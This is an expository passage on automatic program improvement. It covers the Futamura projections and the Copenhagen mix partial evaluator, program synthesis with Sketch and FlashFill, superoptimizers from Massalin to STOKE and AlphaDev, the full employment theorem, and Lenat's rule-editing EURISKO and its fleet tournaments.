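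The third projection specializes mix to itself. The usual name for the result is cogen, short for compiler generator.

cogen = mix(mix, mix)

Then cogen(interpreter) = mix(mix, interpreter) = compiler. Anyone who has cogen can give it an interpreter for a language and get back a compiler for that language. Finally, applying cogen to mix gives

cogen(mix) = mix(mix, mix) = cogen

so the compiler generator reproduces itself, and is a fixed point like a compiler that has compiled its own source code.

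The equations also hold when the first program is not an interpreter. A general parser, for example, takes a grammar and a text. Specializing it to one grammar gives a parser for that grammar, and applying cogen to the general parser gives a parser generator like yacc, which was written by hand. Hans Dybkjær, a student in Copenhagen, produced reasonable parser generators this way in 1985, after some experimentation.

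Futamura's 1971 paper contains only the first two projections. The third appears in his 1973 internal report, and researchers in Sweden and the Soviet Union independently found some or all of the three during the 1970s. *Partial Evaluation of Computation Process* (Futamura, 1999), a revised reprint of the 1971 paper, describes the method as "still in the conceptual stage". Futamura had written a partial evaluator and used it to translate programs, but producing a useful compiler with the second projection requires a partial evaluator that can specialize itself well, and nobody had one until 1984.

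### Getting mix to specialize itself

Neil Jones, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, began working on the problem in late 1983 with Harald Søndergaard, a teaching assistant, and hoped to have a working system by mid-January. Peter Sestoft, a third-year student, joined a few months later. The three wrote mix in a very small subset of Lisp because it had to process every feature of the language they wrote it in.

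Their main difficulty was deciding what to do with function calls. In the power example, mix replaced every call with its formula, and this ended because n fell to zero. If instead x is 2 and n is unknown, replacing power(n, 2) with its formula introduces the calls power(n/2, 2) and power(n − 1, 2). Replacing those introduces more, and the process never ends because mix cannot evaluate any test of n. But if mix leaves too many calls in place, it returns little more than the original program.

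The early versions made this choice for each call as they reached it. When the team applied them to themselves, they either ran forever or left too much work undone. Sestoft once started a run, went to lunch, and came back to an angry computer operator because the output had filled the department's remaining disk space, about 20 MB. The team began calling its designs TOUPE, for "Tomorrow's Outdated Useless Partial Evaluator".

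The solution was to make these choices in advance. Before mix starts, a stage called binding-time analysis marks each part of the program as static if it depends only on input that will be available, or dynamic if it may depend on the rest. In the toy interpreter, `command == "double"` is static and `x * 2` is dynamic. Mix then carries out the static parts and copies the dynamic ones into its output.

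Sestoft and Søndergaard explain why binding-time analysis matters so much for self-application. In mix(mix, interpreter), one copy of mix runs and specializes a second copy, which has the interpreter but not the source program. Without the marks, the second copy has no information about which of the interpreter's two inputs will arrive first. The resulting "compiler" would have to handle both orders, including the useless case in which x arrives before the program. With the marks, the running copy can discard everything that concerns that case. Jones and colleagues report that compilers generated without binding-time analysis were typically about a hundred times larger and much less efficient.

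By October 1984 the partial evaluator mix could generate compilers and a compiler generator. Jones, Sestoft and Søndergaard announced the result in *An experiment in partial evaluation* (1985). A person still had to mark which function calls mix should replace, and the team automated this over the next two years.

People also had to write interpreters in a style that suited the analysis. Many Lisp interpreters store variables as a list of pairs, such as "width, 7". The names are static and the values are dynamic, but the analysis could only give one mark to the whole list. It therefore treated the names as dynamic too, and the specialized program came out almost unchanged. Keeping the names and values in separate lists solved the problem.

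### How much faster the results were

In *The Structure of a Self-Applicable Partial Evaluator*, Sestoft (1985) timed each projection on a VAX 785, using a small language with assignments, conditions and loops. Each row of the table compares two ways of getting the same result. The last column gives the speedups that Jones and colleagues measured for the later, fully automatic version.

| Task | Slower way | Faster way | Speedup, 1985 | Speedup, 1989 |
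|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a program | interpreter, 6.66 s | target program, 0.98 s | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| Compile the program | mix, 3.18 s | generated compiler, 0.16 s | 19.9 | 2.4 |
| Produce the compiler | mix, 68.10 s | cogen, 4.26 s | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| Produce cogen | mix, 478.58 s | cogen, 26.88 s | 17.8 | 1.5 |

The generated compiler was usable. It had 381 lines, compared with 105 for the interpreter. Sestoft judged it not much larger than a hand-written equivalent, although some of its code was obviously superfluous. Compiling the program and running the result took 1.14 seconds, just over a sixth of the time needed to interpret it.

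The later speedups are smaller in the last three rows mainly because mix had improved. Its main stage now took 59 seconds to produce cogen instead of 479, so specialization had less room to speed it up. The 1989 figures also include the time for marking the program and tidying the output, which the 1985 figures leave out.

The last row shows the fixed point in practice. In 1985 cogen produced a copy of itself almost 18 times as fast as mix could produce it, but the copy was the same program, so repeating the process gives no further speedup, as with GCC's builds.

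### Partial evaluation in use today

Few developers adopted the second and third projections. *Tutorial on Online Partial Evaluation* (2011) considered Futamura's goal of an automatic compiler generator "largely" abandoned. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) suggests this is because compilers need many optimizations besides specialization, and their developers would rather write these by hand than build them into a partial evaluator. The first projection has been adopted more widely, because many popular languages start with only an interpreter and their users want more speed.

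GraalVM, a system for running programs in several languages, includes a framework, Truffle, that applies the first projection while a program is running. Developers have used it for Ruby and JavaScript, among others. They must write the interpreter as a tree of objects built from Truffle's classes. In *Partial Evaluation, Whole-Program Compilation*, Fallin and Bernstein (2024) add that Truffle is complex and that programs take a long time to reach full speed.

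PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, uses a related method called tracing. Its developers wrote a Python interpreter in a restricted form of Python. When a loop in the user's program runs often, PyPy records the operations the interpreter performs during one pass and compiles that record, leaving out the interpreter's own bookkeeping. If a later pass takes a different branch, PyPy goes back to interpreting. Tracing can't begin until the program is running, whereas partial evaluation can compile a program before its first run.

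Fallin and Bernstein wanted a tool for existing interpreters written in ordinary languages such as C. Their partial evaluator, weval, processes interpreters that a standard compiler has translated into WebAssembly, a portable code format for browsers and servers. The main obstacle is the interpreter's loop. A conventional optimizer analyses all passes through a loop together. Because the interpreter's position in the source program differs from pass to pass, the optimizer treats the position as unknown and can simplify nothing. The interpreter's developer therefore adds a line that makes weval analyse each position separately. If that line is in the wrong place, the output may be slow, but it will still be correct.

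The first test of weval used a toy interpreter running a program that adds up the numbers to 100 million. The interpreter, in WebAssembly, took 12.69 times as long as an equivalent C program. Weval reduced this to 4.53 times with the extra line, and to 1.01 times after the developer also marked where the interpreter kept its variables.

Real interpreters gained less. JavaScript programs ran 2.17 times as fast on average in a WebAssembly version of SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. In a few simple tests, Lua programs ran 1.84 times as fast after three hours' work by people who had never seen the Lua interpreter's code. Compiling a set of JavaScript benchmarks also enlarged the SpiderMonkey file from 8 MiB to 52 MiB.

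On an ordinary processor, SpiderMonkey can also use an optimizing compiler, which makes programs run 3.86 times as fast as its simpler compiler does. The simpler compiler does about the same kind of work as weval. The optimizing compiler produces faster code by observing which types of data a program handles and compiling for those types. Neither the interpreter nor the source program contains this information, so weval cannot get it by specializing the interpreter to the program. Fallin and Bernstein plan to collect it during an earlier run.

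### What the interpreter's author supplies

*The magic mix* states that a compiler generator can produce a compiler for any language that already has an interpreter, provided the interpreter is written in the language that mix processes. An interpreter completely defines what each program in its language does, so if the toy interpreter added 2 for "increment" by mistake, every compiler generated from it would produce code that adds 2.

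This still saves people work. A compiler writer has to keep track of which actions happen during compilation and which happen when the program runs. An interpreter does everything at once, so its writer can ignore this division, and binding-time analysis works it out afterwards. But Mix does not help produce fast machine code, which was the FORTRAN team's main task, because its output is another Lisp program that an ordinary compiler then has to translate.

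Sestoft tested the partial evaluator mix on an interpreter he had written for mix's own subset of Lisp, in that same subset. When he used mix to specialize the interpreter to a program p, the output was p with only its function names changed. Mix had removed all the overhead of interpretation but had not otherwise improved the program.

The program in the 1989 timing test calculates 5⁵ by generating and counting all 3,125 sequences of five items drawn from a set of five. Compilation made it 8.1 times as fast, but the compiled program still goes through all 3,125 sequences, while the specialized power function needs three multiplications. Jones and colleagues expected this, writing that partial evaluation can speed up a program by a large constant factor but in general is unlikely to give gains that grow with the size of the task. A larger gain usually needs a different method, which mix does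 not search for.

A better compiler generator likewise needs a better partial evaluator to start from. In *An experiment with the fourth Futamura projection*, Glück took two partial evaluators for a simple flowchart language and used a third, Unmix, to turn them into two new compiler generators. These differed from the generator that Unmix produces from itself, so the process had reached new fixed points, but only because people had written two new partial evaluators.

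## Program synthesis and the search for faster code

Compilers and partial evaluators start from a program that already contains a method, whereas a program synthesizer starts from a specification and has to find a method that satisfies it. For example, the sorting specification "return the same numbers, smallest first" contains no instructions for comparing or swapping numbers, and many methods satisfy it.

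### Programs from proofs

The logician Alonzo Church posed a version of this problem for electronic circuits in 1957. He asked for a procedure that would take a requirement, written in a logical language, relating a circuit's output at each moment to the inputs it receives, and either produce a circuit that meets it or establish that none exists. For example, a circuit that stores one bit can meet the requirement "the output must repeat the previous input", but no circuit can meet "the output must equal the next input", because it would have to predict the future. In 1969 Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber found such a procedure for one important logical language, though it is far too slow for large requirements.

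In 1980 Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger treated synthesis as theorem proving. Suppose that someone wants a program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b. The theorem to prove is that for every a and b there is a number z that equals one of them and is at least as large as both. The proof has two cases. If a ≥ b, choose z = a, and otherwise choose z = b. The program can be read straight off the proof:

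```
if a >= b then a else b
```

A split into cases in the proof becomes an "if" in the program, and a proof by induction becomes a function that calls itself. The program needs no testing, because the proof shows that it meets the specification. But somebody has to write a complete specification and supply enough basic facts about the data the program handles, such as numbers or lists. Course slides from the University of Washington contrast this deductive approach with inductive synthesis, which can start from a partial specification, such as a few examples, and needs no such facts. Inductive synthesis is often less efficient and offers weaker guarantees.

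### Filling the holes in a sketch

In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006), the programmer writes both a specification and a sketch, which is a program with holes marked `??`. The synthesizer, called Sketch, fills each hole with a constant so that the finished program matches the specification.

One of their examples finds the lowest zero in a group of bits. In 1011, the lowest zero is the third bit from the right, so the answer is 0100. If there is no zero, the answer is 0000. The specification is a simple loop that checks the bits one at a time, starting from the right. The programmer suspects that a few instructions could do the job without a loop, but can't remember the details, and writes this sketch:

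```
~(x + ??) & (x + ??)
```

Here `~` flips every bit, and `&` gives a 1 only where both sides have a 1. Let P(x) be the output that the specification requires for input x, and let S(x, c) be the output of the sketch when the constants c fill its holes. The synthesizer has to solve

∃c ∀x: P(x) = S(x, c)

In words, some choice of constants makes the specification hold for every input. With 4-bit numbers, a computer could try all 256 pairs of constants on all 16 inputs. With 32-bit numbers, it would face 2⁶⁴ pairs and 2³² inputs.

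Sketch avoids most of this work by using a proposer and a checker. The proposer looks for constants that work on a short list of inputs, which at first contains only one. The checker then looks for any input on which the proposed program fails. If it finds one, it adds that input, called a counterexample, to the list, and the proposer searches again. This method is called counterexample-guided synthesis. The proposer and checker are both SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true.

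The table shows one possible run on 4-bit numbers, starting from the input 0000. Additions wrap around, so 1111 + 1 = 0000.

| Round | Inputs on the list | Pairs that work on all of them | Pair proposed | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 27 | 2 and 1 | 0001 |
| 2 | 0000, 0001 | 9 | 4 and 1 | 0011 |
| 3 | 0000, 0001, 0011 | 3 | 8 and 1 | 0111 |
| 4 | 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 | 1 | 0 and 1 | none |

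In the first round, the proposer picks 2 and 1. For the input 0000, x + 2 is 0010, which flips to 1101, and x + 1 is 0001. The only position where both have a 1 is the last, so the result is 0001, as required. For the input 0001, x + 2 is 0011, which flips to 1100, and x + 1 is 0010. They have no 1 in common, so the program returns 0000 when it should return 0010. The next two proposals fail in a similar way. After four rounds only 0 and 1 are left, and the finished program is

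```
~x & (x + 1)
```

It works because adding 1 turns the lowest zero into a 1 and every 1 to its right into a zero, while leaving the bits to its left unchanged. For 1011, x + 1 is 1100 and x with its bits flipped is 0100, so the result is 0100.

The loop must end because every counterexample is new and there are finitely many inputs. If no constants work for every input on the list, the sketch has no solution. In practice the list stays short. Solar-Lezama and colleagues found that the number of rounds depended roughly on how many bits were missing from the sketch, not on how many inputs were possible.

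Their largest test was AES, a standard encryption method. The sketch specified that each round of encryption should combine entries from four tables, but left all 32,768 bits of the tables blank. Sketch filled them in after 655 iterations, which took about 79 minutes. The finished program took 21.3 milliseconds for 50,000 encryptions, compared with 19.7 milliseconds for a hand-optimized version and almost 20 seconds for the specification. The programmer supplied the idea of using tables, which made this speedup possible.

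The search took much longer for longer words. For a program that counts the 1s in a word, the proposer needed 0.08 seconds for 4 bits, 1.1 seconds for 8 bits and 17 minutes for 16 bits. Hints from the programmer could shorten the search. In another set of runs on the 16-bit version, partial information about one kind of hole cut the total time from 27 minutes to 22 seconds. A programmer who built a similar tool, described in *synthesizing loop free programs* (2020), gave up waiting for it to solve some of the harder standard problems.

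Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, describes the aim of sketching as combining the programmer's high-level insights with the computer's ability to manage details. Egolf and Tripakis (2026), in *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties*, apply sketching to programs that call themselves, and use each counterexample to rule out other candidates besides the one it refutes.

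### FlashFill and the cost of longer programs

FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, is probably the most widely used synthesizer of this kind. Its users give an example instead of writing a specification or a sketch. Someone with a column of full names types "A. Lovelace" beside "Ada Lovelace", and FlashFill fills in the rest of the column.

As with "Smith, J.", many programs fit this single example. The A might be the first letter of the name or a fixed letter that belongs in every row. "A. Lovelace" has 11 characters, so there are 10 places to cut it and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to divide it into pieces. Many pieces could come from several sources. FlashFill limits the choice by using a small language that does little more than copy parts of the input, insert fixed text and join the results. Samanta, in *Constraint-based Search I*, uses FlashFill as an example of a synthesizer with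 a special-purpose language. FlashFill saves space by recording the possible sources of each piece instead of listing every program that fits the example. It then ranks the programs and runs the one that seems most likely to suit other rows.

The user checks the results. If every row begins with "A.", the user can type "G. Hopper" beside "Grace Hopper", which eliminates the programs that insert a fixed A. But two programs that agree on both examples could still differ on "Mary Ann Evans", with one producing "M. Evans" and the other "M. Ann Evans", and only the user knows which is right.

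A small language matters because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, consider routines that sort three numbers. Each instruction is one of four types and names two registers, each chosen from four, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 choices at every step. The next table assumes a computer that tests a million programs a second.

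| Instructions | Possible programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 262,144 | 0.3 seconds |
| 5 | 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 7 | 4.4 trillion | 51 days |
| 11 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 million years |

The shortest routine of this type has 11 instructions. A faster computer hardly helps, because each extra instruction multiplies the work by 64.

### Massalin's superoptimizer

A superoptimizer uses an existing program as its specification and searches for a shorter or faster equivalent. A normal optimizing compiler only applies a fixed set of transformations (*Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning*, 2026).

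The term "superoptimizer" comes from Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987), which describes a program that tried every sequence of one machine instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on. It stopped at the first sequence that matched the original program's behavior, so the result was the shortest possible with the instructions it was using.

One of Massalin's examples returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. An ordinary compiler needed nine instructions. Most programmers would use eight, and clever ones could manage with six. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction version with no jumps or explicit comparisons. It relies on the carry, a bit that the processor sets when an addition or subtraction overflows. In the table, x starts in one register and the answer ends up in another, r.

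| Instruction | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add x to itself | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| Subtract r and the carry from r | r = −1 | r = 0 | r = 0 |
| Subtract x and the carry from 0 | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| Add r and the carry to r | r = −1 | r = 0 | r = 1 |

The first version of Massalin's superoptimizer used logic to check whether two programs were equivalent. It could check only about 40 programs a second, which limited it to sequences of three instructions. The next version ran each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs, and because most wrong programs failed at once, it could check 50,000 a second. It could find programs of 12 instructions in several hours.

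These tests did not prove that a program was correct. Massalin inspected the results by hand and had not found a wrong one. The superoptimizer also had to choose from a small selection of instructions, because searching the full set would have been far too slow. Massalin concluded that it was of limited use inside a compiler and worked best as an aid to people writing assembly language.

The results could still improve compilers. Many compilers include a peephole optimizer, which uses a table to replace short sequences of instructions with better ones, and Massalin suggested adding the superoptimizer's discoveries to such tables. The slow search then has to find each replacement only once, and every later user of the compiler benefits. Granlund and Kenner (1992) applied the technique to GCC in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*.

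### Random search with STOKE

Exhaustive search was impractical for longer programs, so Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up the guarantee of finding the best one. Their system, STOKE, repeatedly makes a random change to a program. It may replace an instruction, change what an instruction acts on, or swap two instructions. It then calculates a cost:

cost = errors + slowness

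STOKE measures errors by counting the wrong bits in the program's output on a set of test inputs, with extra penalties for faults such as reading forbidden memory. It estimates slowness by adding up the typical running times of the instructions.

STOKE always keeps a change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by d, STOKE keeps it with probability e^(−0.1d), which is 37% for a rise of 10 and 0.7% for a rise of 50. If it rejected every change that raised the cost, the search would stop at the first program that no single change could improve.

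Proving that two programs are equivalent is slow. The theorem prover could complete fewer than 100 proofs a second, while STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests. STOKE therefore attempts a proof only when a program has passed every test. If the proof fails, the prover supplies an input on which the two programs differ, and STOKE adds that input to its tests, much as Sketch does.

An early version of STOKE could usually match GCC's optimized code but rarely an expert's. Small changes that each keep the program correct can lead from unoptimized code to GCC's version, but an expert may use a different method. Schkufza and colleagues therefore split the search into two phases. The first starts from random instructions and considers only correctness, so it may find a new method. The second also considers speed.

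One test of STOKE used a multiplication routine from the encryption library OpenSSL. GCC's version did four 64-bit multiplications and combined the results, but STOKE found a single instruction that did the same work. STOKE's routine had 11 instructions and ran 1.6 times as fast as GCC's and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version.

STOKE needs partly correct programs to score better than useless ones, but for some tasks they don't. One is rounding a number up to the next power of two. The right answer in binary always contains exactly one 1, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong on each test. It scores well but contains no part of a solution. STOKE also could not optimize loops, only the code between them.

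Later researchers extended random search to longer programs for particular uses. K2, presented in *Synthesizing Safe and Efficient Kernel Extensions for Packet Processing* (2021), optimizes small programs that handle network traffic inside Linux. It can process programs of more than 100 instructions and takes about 22 minutes on average to find its best version.

### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, replaced random changes with learned ones. Their system, Google DeepMind's AlphaDev, is based on AlphaZero and treats programming as a single-player game in which each move adds an instruction to the end of the program. AlphaDev runs the program on test inputs and receives a reward for correct outputs and for short or fast code. A neural network estimates which instructions are promising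 and how well the finished program will do. AlphaDev uses these estimates to guide its search, then trains the network on the games it has played.

The system worked on routines that sort three, four or five numbers. Larger sorting programs call these routines again and again. Tests can prove such a routine correct if it only compares and moves numbers, because its behaviour then depends only on their order. Three numbers have just 13 possible orders, including ties.

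| Numbers to sort | Instructions, best human version | Instructions, AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 |

AlphaDev removed a redundant instruction from a human-written routine. At one point the routine calculates the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so calculating the smaller of A and B is enough.

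The developers translated the routines back into C++, and LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler tools, adopted them in its standard C++ library. According to *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, sorting became up to 70% faster for five numbers, but only about 1.7% faster for more than 250,000. The gain is smaller for long sorts because they use the short routines only for their smallest pieces. AlphaDev's discoveries account for only part of the 70%, because some of the gain came from removing jumps, which people had already done in the human routines in the table.

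These gains would add little to a self-improving system. If a program spent 5% of its time sorting long lists, the new routines would cut its running time by less than 0.1%.

### What followed AlphaDev

Mankowitz and colleagues also reported from an exhaustive search that no program could sort three numbers in fewer than 17 instructions. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents one with 14 instructions and another with 15. The first uses a loop, and the second looks up each number's position in a small table. The 17-instruction minimum can therefore hold only for the limited set of instructions that AlphaDev used.

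Neri also wrote a straightforward C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions. AlphaDev's 17-instruction version took 6% to 29% longer to run, depending on the compiler and processor. The shortest program is not always the fastest, because processors can carry out some instructions at the same time.

Ullrich and Hack then showed that sorting routines could be found without machine learning. They built programs one instruction at a time and ran each unfinished program on every possible order of the numbers. As a program sorts, different starting orders turn into the same arrangement, so the number of arrangements left measures progress. Their fastest search discarded any unfinished program that had more arrangements left than the best program one instruction shorter. It also merged programs that had the same effect.

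| Numbers to sort | AlphaDev | Ullrich and Hack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| 5 | about 17.5 hours | 11 minutes |

Their search ran on an ordinary notebook computer, while AlphaDev used specialized AI chips. For three numbers, a brute-force search would take millions of years, but knowledge about sorting cut that to a tenth of a second. People had to supply that knowledge, whereas AlphaDev learned where to look by playing. For five numbers, each system examined roughly 6 million programs.

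Ullrich and Hack ran a separate two-week search that discarded no possible solution, and proved that AlphaDev's routine for sorting four numbers is as short as possible with its set of instructions. AlphaDev therefore could not have improved on the length of the human version, which it had matched.

*Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) reports that general-purpose superoptimizers can still take hours and handle only small pieces of code, so programmers don't use them in everyday work. The optimizations they find are also very specific. A superoptimizer might find that multiplying by 8 is the same as shifting the bits three places to the left, but a compiler's developers would want the general rule, which covers every power of two and states when it applies. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) uses language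 models to work out such rules from single cases.

Language models can also rewrite the code themselves. *InCoder-32B* (2026) describes SuperCoder, a set of 8,072 assembly programs that GCC has already optimized. A model has to make each one faster without changing its results. The programs average 130 lines and include loops, so they are well beyond what Massalin's search or STOKE could handle. But SuperCoder checks the results with tests rather than proofs, and on average the tests miss about an eighth of the programs' branches.

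*The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies, describes a tradeoff between safety and the chance of finding new optimizations. A model that only selects from a compiler's existing transformations produces safe results but can't discover a new optimization. If it writes new code, it might discover one, but something else has to check that code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve takes the second approach.

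A model can make a program faster without removing the inefficiency it was meant to fix. *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* (2026), which tests models on inefficiencies that remain even after aggressive compiler optimization, therefore examines the structure of the new code as well as its speed.

### Why no optimizer is perfect

A perfect size optimizer would take any program and return the shortest one that behaves the same way. No such optimizer can exist, because it would solve the halting problem.

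The proof starts with any program q, with its input already built in. Replace every instruction that prints something with one that does nothing, and call the result p. The new program is silent, and it stops exactly when q would have stopped. Now give p to the perfect optimizer. If p runs forever, it never does anything that a user could observe, so the shortest equivalent is a single instruction that jumps back to itself:

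```
LOOP  jump to LOOP
```

If p stops, the optimizer has to return a program that also stops, so it can't return this loop. Checking whether the optimizer returned the loop would therefore show whether q stops. Since no program can determine that for every q, there is no perfect optimizer.

This does not contradict Massalin's guarantee. The superoptimizer's programs had no loops, so they always stopped, and with inputs of a fixed size an exhaustive check is possible in principle. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. On a real computer, whose memory is finite, one could run p until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would show that it would never stop. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this would rarely be practical.

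The computer scientist Andrew Appel called a consequence of this result the "full employment theorem for compiler writers". It states that for every optimizing compiler there is a better one. Let A be an optimizer that always finishes and never changes what a program does. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own source code, so there is a program p that follows these instructions:

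1. Run A on the source code of p.
2. If the result is the one-instruction loop, stop.
3. Otherwise, run forever without printing anything.

If A turned p into the loop, p would stop and the loop would not, so A would have changed what p does. A must therefore return something else, but then p runs forever and A has failed to find the shortest version of p. A better optimizer, B, returns the loop when its input is p and otherwise does the same as A. Applying the same construction to B gives a third optimizer, and so on without end.

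A short program could carry out these steps and produce an endless series of optimizers, each better than the last. But each would beat its predecessor on only one program, which nobody would want to run, and the method of producing the next optimizer would never improve. An endless series of improvements is therefore not enough for open-ended self-improvement.

The theorem rules out an optimizer that nobody could improve. It doesn't limit how much better optimizers can become on the programs people use, so it is compatible with steady gains like the 4% a year that Proebsting estimated. It doesn't guarantee such gains either, since an optimizer could be perfect for every useful program and still fail on p. Despite its name, the theorem applies whether or not the compiler writers are human, and language-model agents have already begun adding optimizations to LLVM.

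## EURISKO, a program that edited its own rules

Massalin's superoptimizer searched the same way no matter how many programs it had found. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted a program that could also discover better ways to search. His first attempt, AM, dates from the mid-1970s. Its successor, EURISKO, entered its first tournament in 1981.

### AM's mathematical concepts

AM, short for Automated Mathematician, started with simple ideas about sets and used 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for new concepts. Some altered or combined existing concepts. Others rated the results. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), a concept could gain interest from the number of its examples or its links to concepts that AM already rated highly. AM used the ratings to choose what to explore next.

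A short piece of Lisp defined each concept. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, gives the example of a set whose members are all sets. In simplified form, the definition is

```lisp
(and (set? s) (every set? s))
```

AM could replace "set" with "list" throughout:

```lisp
(and (list? s) (every list? s))
```

AM then treated the new code as the definition of a new concept and looked for examples. The substitution is mechanical, but "a list of lists" happens to be a sensible idea. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in an hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

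Kenneth Haase of MIT later rebuilt parts of Lenat's programs. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) explains that AM reached the prime numbers through a rule for overlapping concepts. If some but not most examples of one concept were also examples of another, AM defined the overlap and studied it. Some factorizations were pairs, so AM grouped these and examined the numbers they belonged to. These numbers were the primes, such as 7, whose only divisors are 1 and 7. Another rule then restricted addition to primes, which led AM to propose Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

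AM eventually stopped finding much of interest. Lenat at first thought this was because its fixed rules did not suit the new fields it had reached, so he set out to write a program that could explore the rules themselves.

### Rules that act on rules

EURISKO stored everything it worked with, including its rules, as records divided into labelled slots. This is part of its record for a weapon in a war game:

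| Slot | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | Offensive weapon, defensive weapon | The categories it belongs to |
| Worth | 100, originally 500 | How useful the weapon is on a ship |
| MyWorth | 400, originally 500 | How useful the record has been to EURISKO |
| MyCreator | DLenat | Who or what made the record |

Both scores ran from 0 to 1,000. The weapon's Worth fell because simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to be immune to it. MyWorth fell because EURISKO had spent time comparing the weapon with others and learned little.

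A rule's record contained the conditions for using the rule and the actions to take. Because this record had the same form as any other, one rule could examine, copy or change another. EURISKO repeatedly picked a topic, a task within that topic and the rules that seemed relevant, then recorded how long the rules took and what they produced. Other things being equal, it preferred rules with a higher Worth.

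Lenat describes one edit in detail. A rule called H12 had often succeeded, and a second rule recommended generalizing anything that had. A third rule made a copy of H12 that replaced AND with OR between the conditions in its relevance test. The copy passed its test more often than H12 but was useful no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. EURISKO also wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including "never replace AND by OR" in a rule's conditions. Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and tracked the results. It eventually kept the rule about AND and OR, along with a variant of one other.

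### From extreme to nearly extreme

In Yudkowsky's best-known example, EURISKO began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". According to Lenat, the second rule came from designing fleets for the war game, not from a direct edit like the one to H12.

At first EURISKO changed its fleets at random and tested them in simulated battles. After each battle it listed the differences between winner and loser and wrote several rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one fitted the results, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke another, and tested those too.

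The early lessons favoured extremes, such as more ships and more armour, but the best designs stopped just short of them. The final fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100, and most had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum. They carried one of each type of small weapon rather than none or many. EURISKO derived a general rule from these cases, that the right choice in fleet design is almost always just short of an extreme. When the game's rules changed the next year, it used this rule to design a ship with practically no defence that played a key part in the new fleet.

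### The fleet tournaments

The game was *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*. Each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet, following more than 100 pages of rules. A ship had about 50 features with roughly ten options each, so there were about 10⁵⁰ possible designs. The battles needed little tactical skill, so the better fleet usually won.

Lenat entered 146 game concepts by hand and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, close to what the game's designers had calculated was best. Most human players brought similar fleets to the 1981 national tournament. EURISKO's fleet was mostly small, slow, heavily armoured ships with many missiles. In a typical first exchange of fire it lost about 15 ships and destroyed 5, which left it with 81 ships against the enemy's 15, and after four more exchanges the enemy had none.

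The fleet also included a tiny ship that nothing could hit. EURISKO had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a poor fleet. If the battle went badly, the tiny ship could hold the line while the others were repaired, so the fleet could not lose. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who surrendered without fighting.

EURISKO's fleet won all six rounds, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organizers then changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had used, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet, which was fast and unarmoured.

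These wins are good evidence that the fleets were strong, because independent opponents had good reason to try to beat them. They are weaker evidence that only EURISKO could have found such designs, since the runner-up in 1981 had also brought a fleet with heavy armour, few large weapons and low agility. Lenat acknowledged that most of the discoveries exploited oddities in the game. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the 100 left after the first hit were still enough.

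EURISKO's search took 1,300 hours of computing time, and about every 12 hours Lenat went through the results, deleting rules he thought wrong and rewarding those he understood and liked. He put the credit at about 60% his and 40% EURISKO's, and thought that neither could have won without the other. He wrote that the program produced all the unusual designs, but that he recognized the importance of some of them and removed errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of time. The 60/40 split was his own judgement, and testing it would have required a run without his pruning.

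### Circuits, mathematics and its own code

In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (1982), Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons applied EURISKO to three-dimensional electronic devices. The program generated an arrangement of materials, worked out how it would behave, and evaluated it. At first it worked with individual charge carriers and quickly reinvented known parts such as a standard transistor. Gibbons, the team's electronics expert, decided that this level was too detailed and had the program work with paths of current instead. He expected to find ways to build whatever it designed.

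EURISKO's rules about symmetry soon led to a compact device that computed two logical functions, NAND and OR, at the same time. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. Lenat regarded circuits and fleets as EURISKO's two most successful fields, and thought both suited it because people had explored them little.

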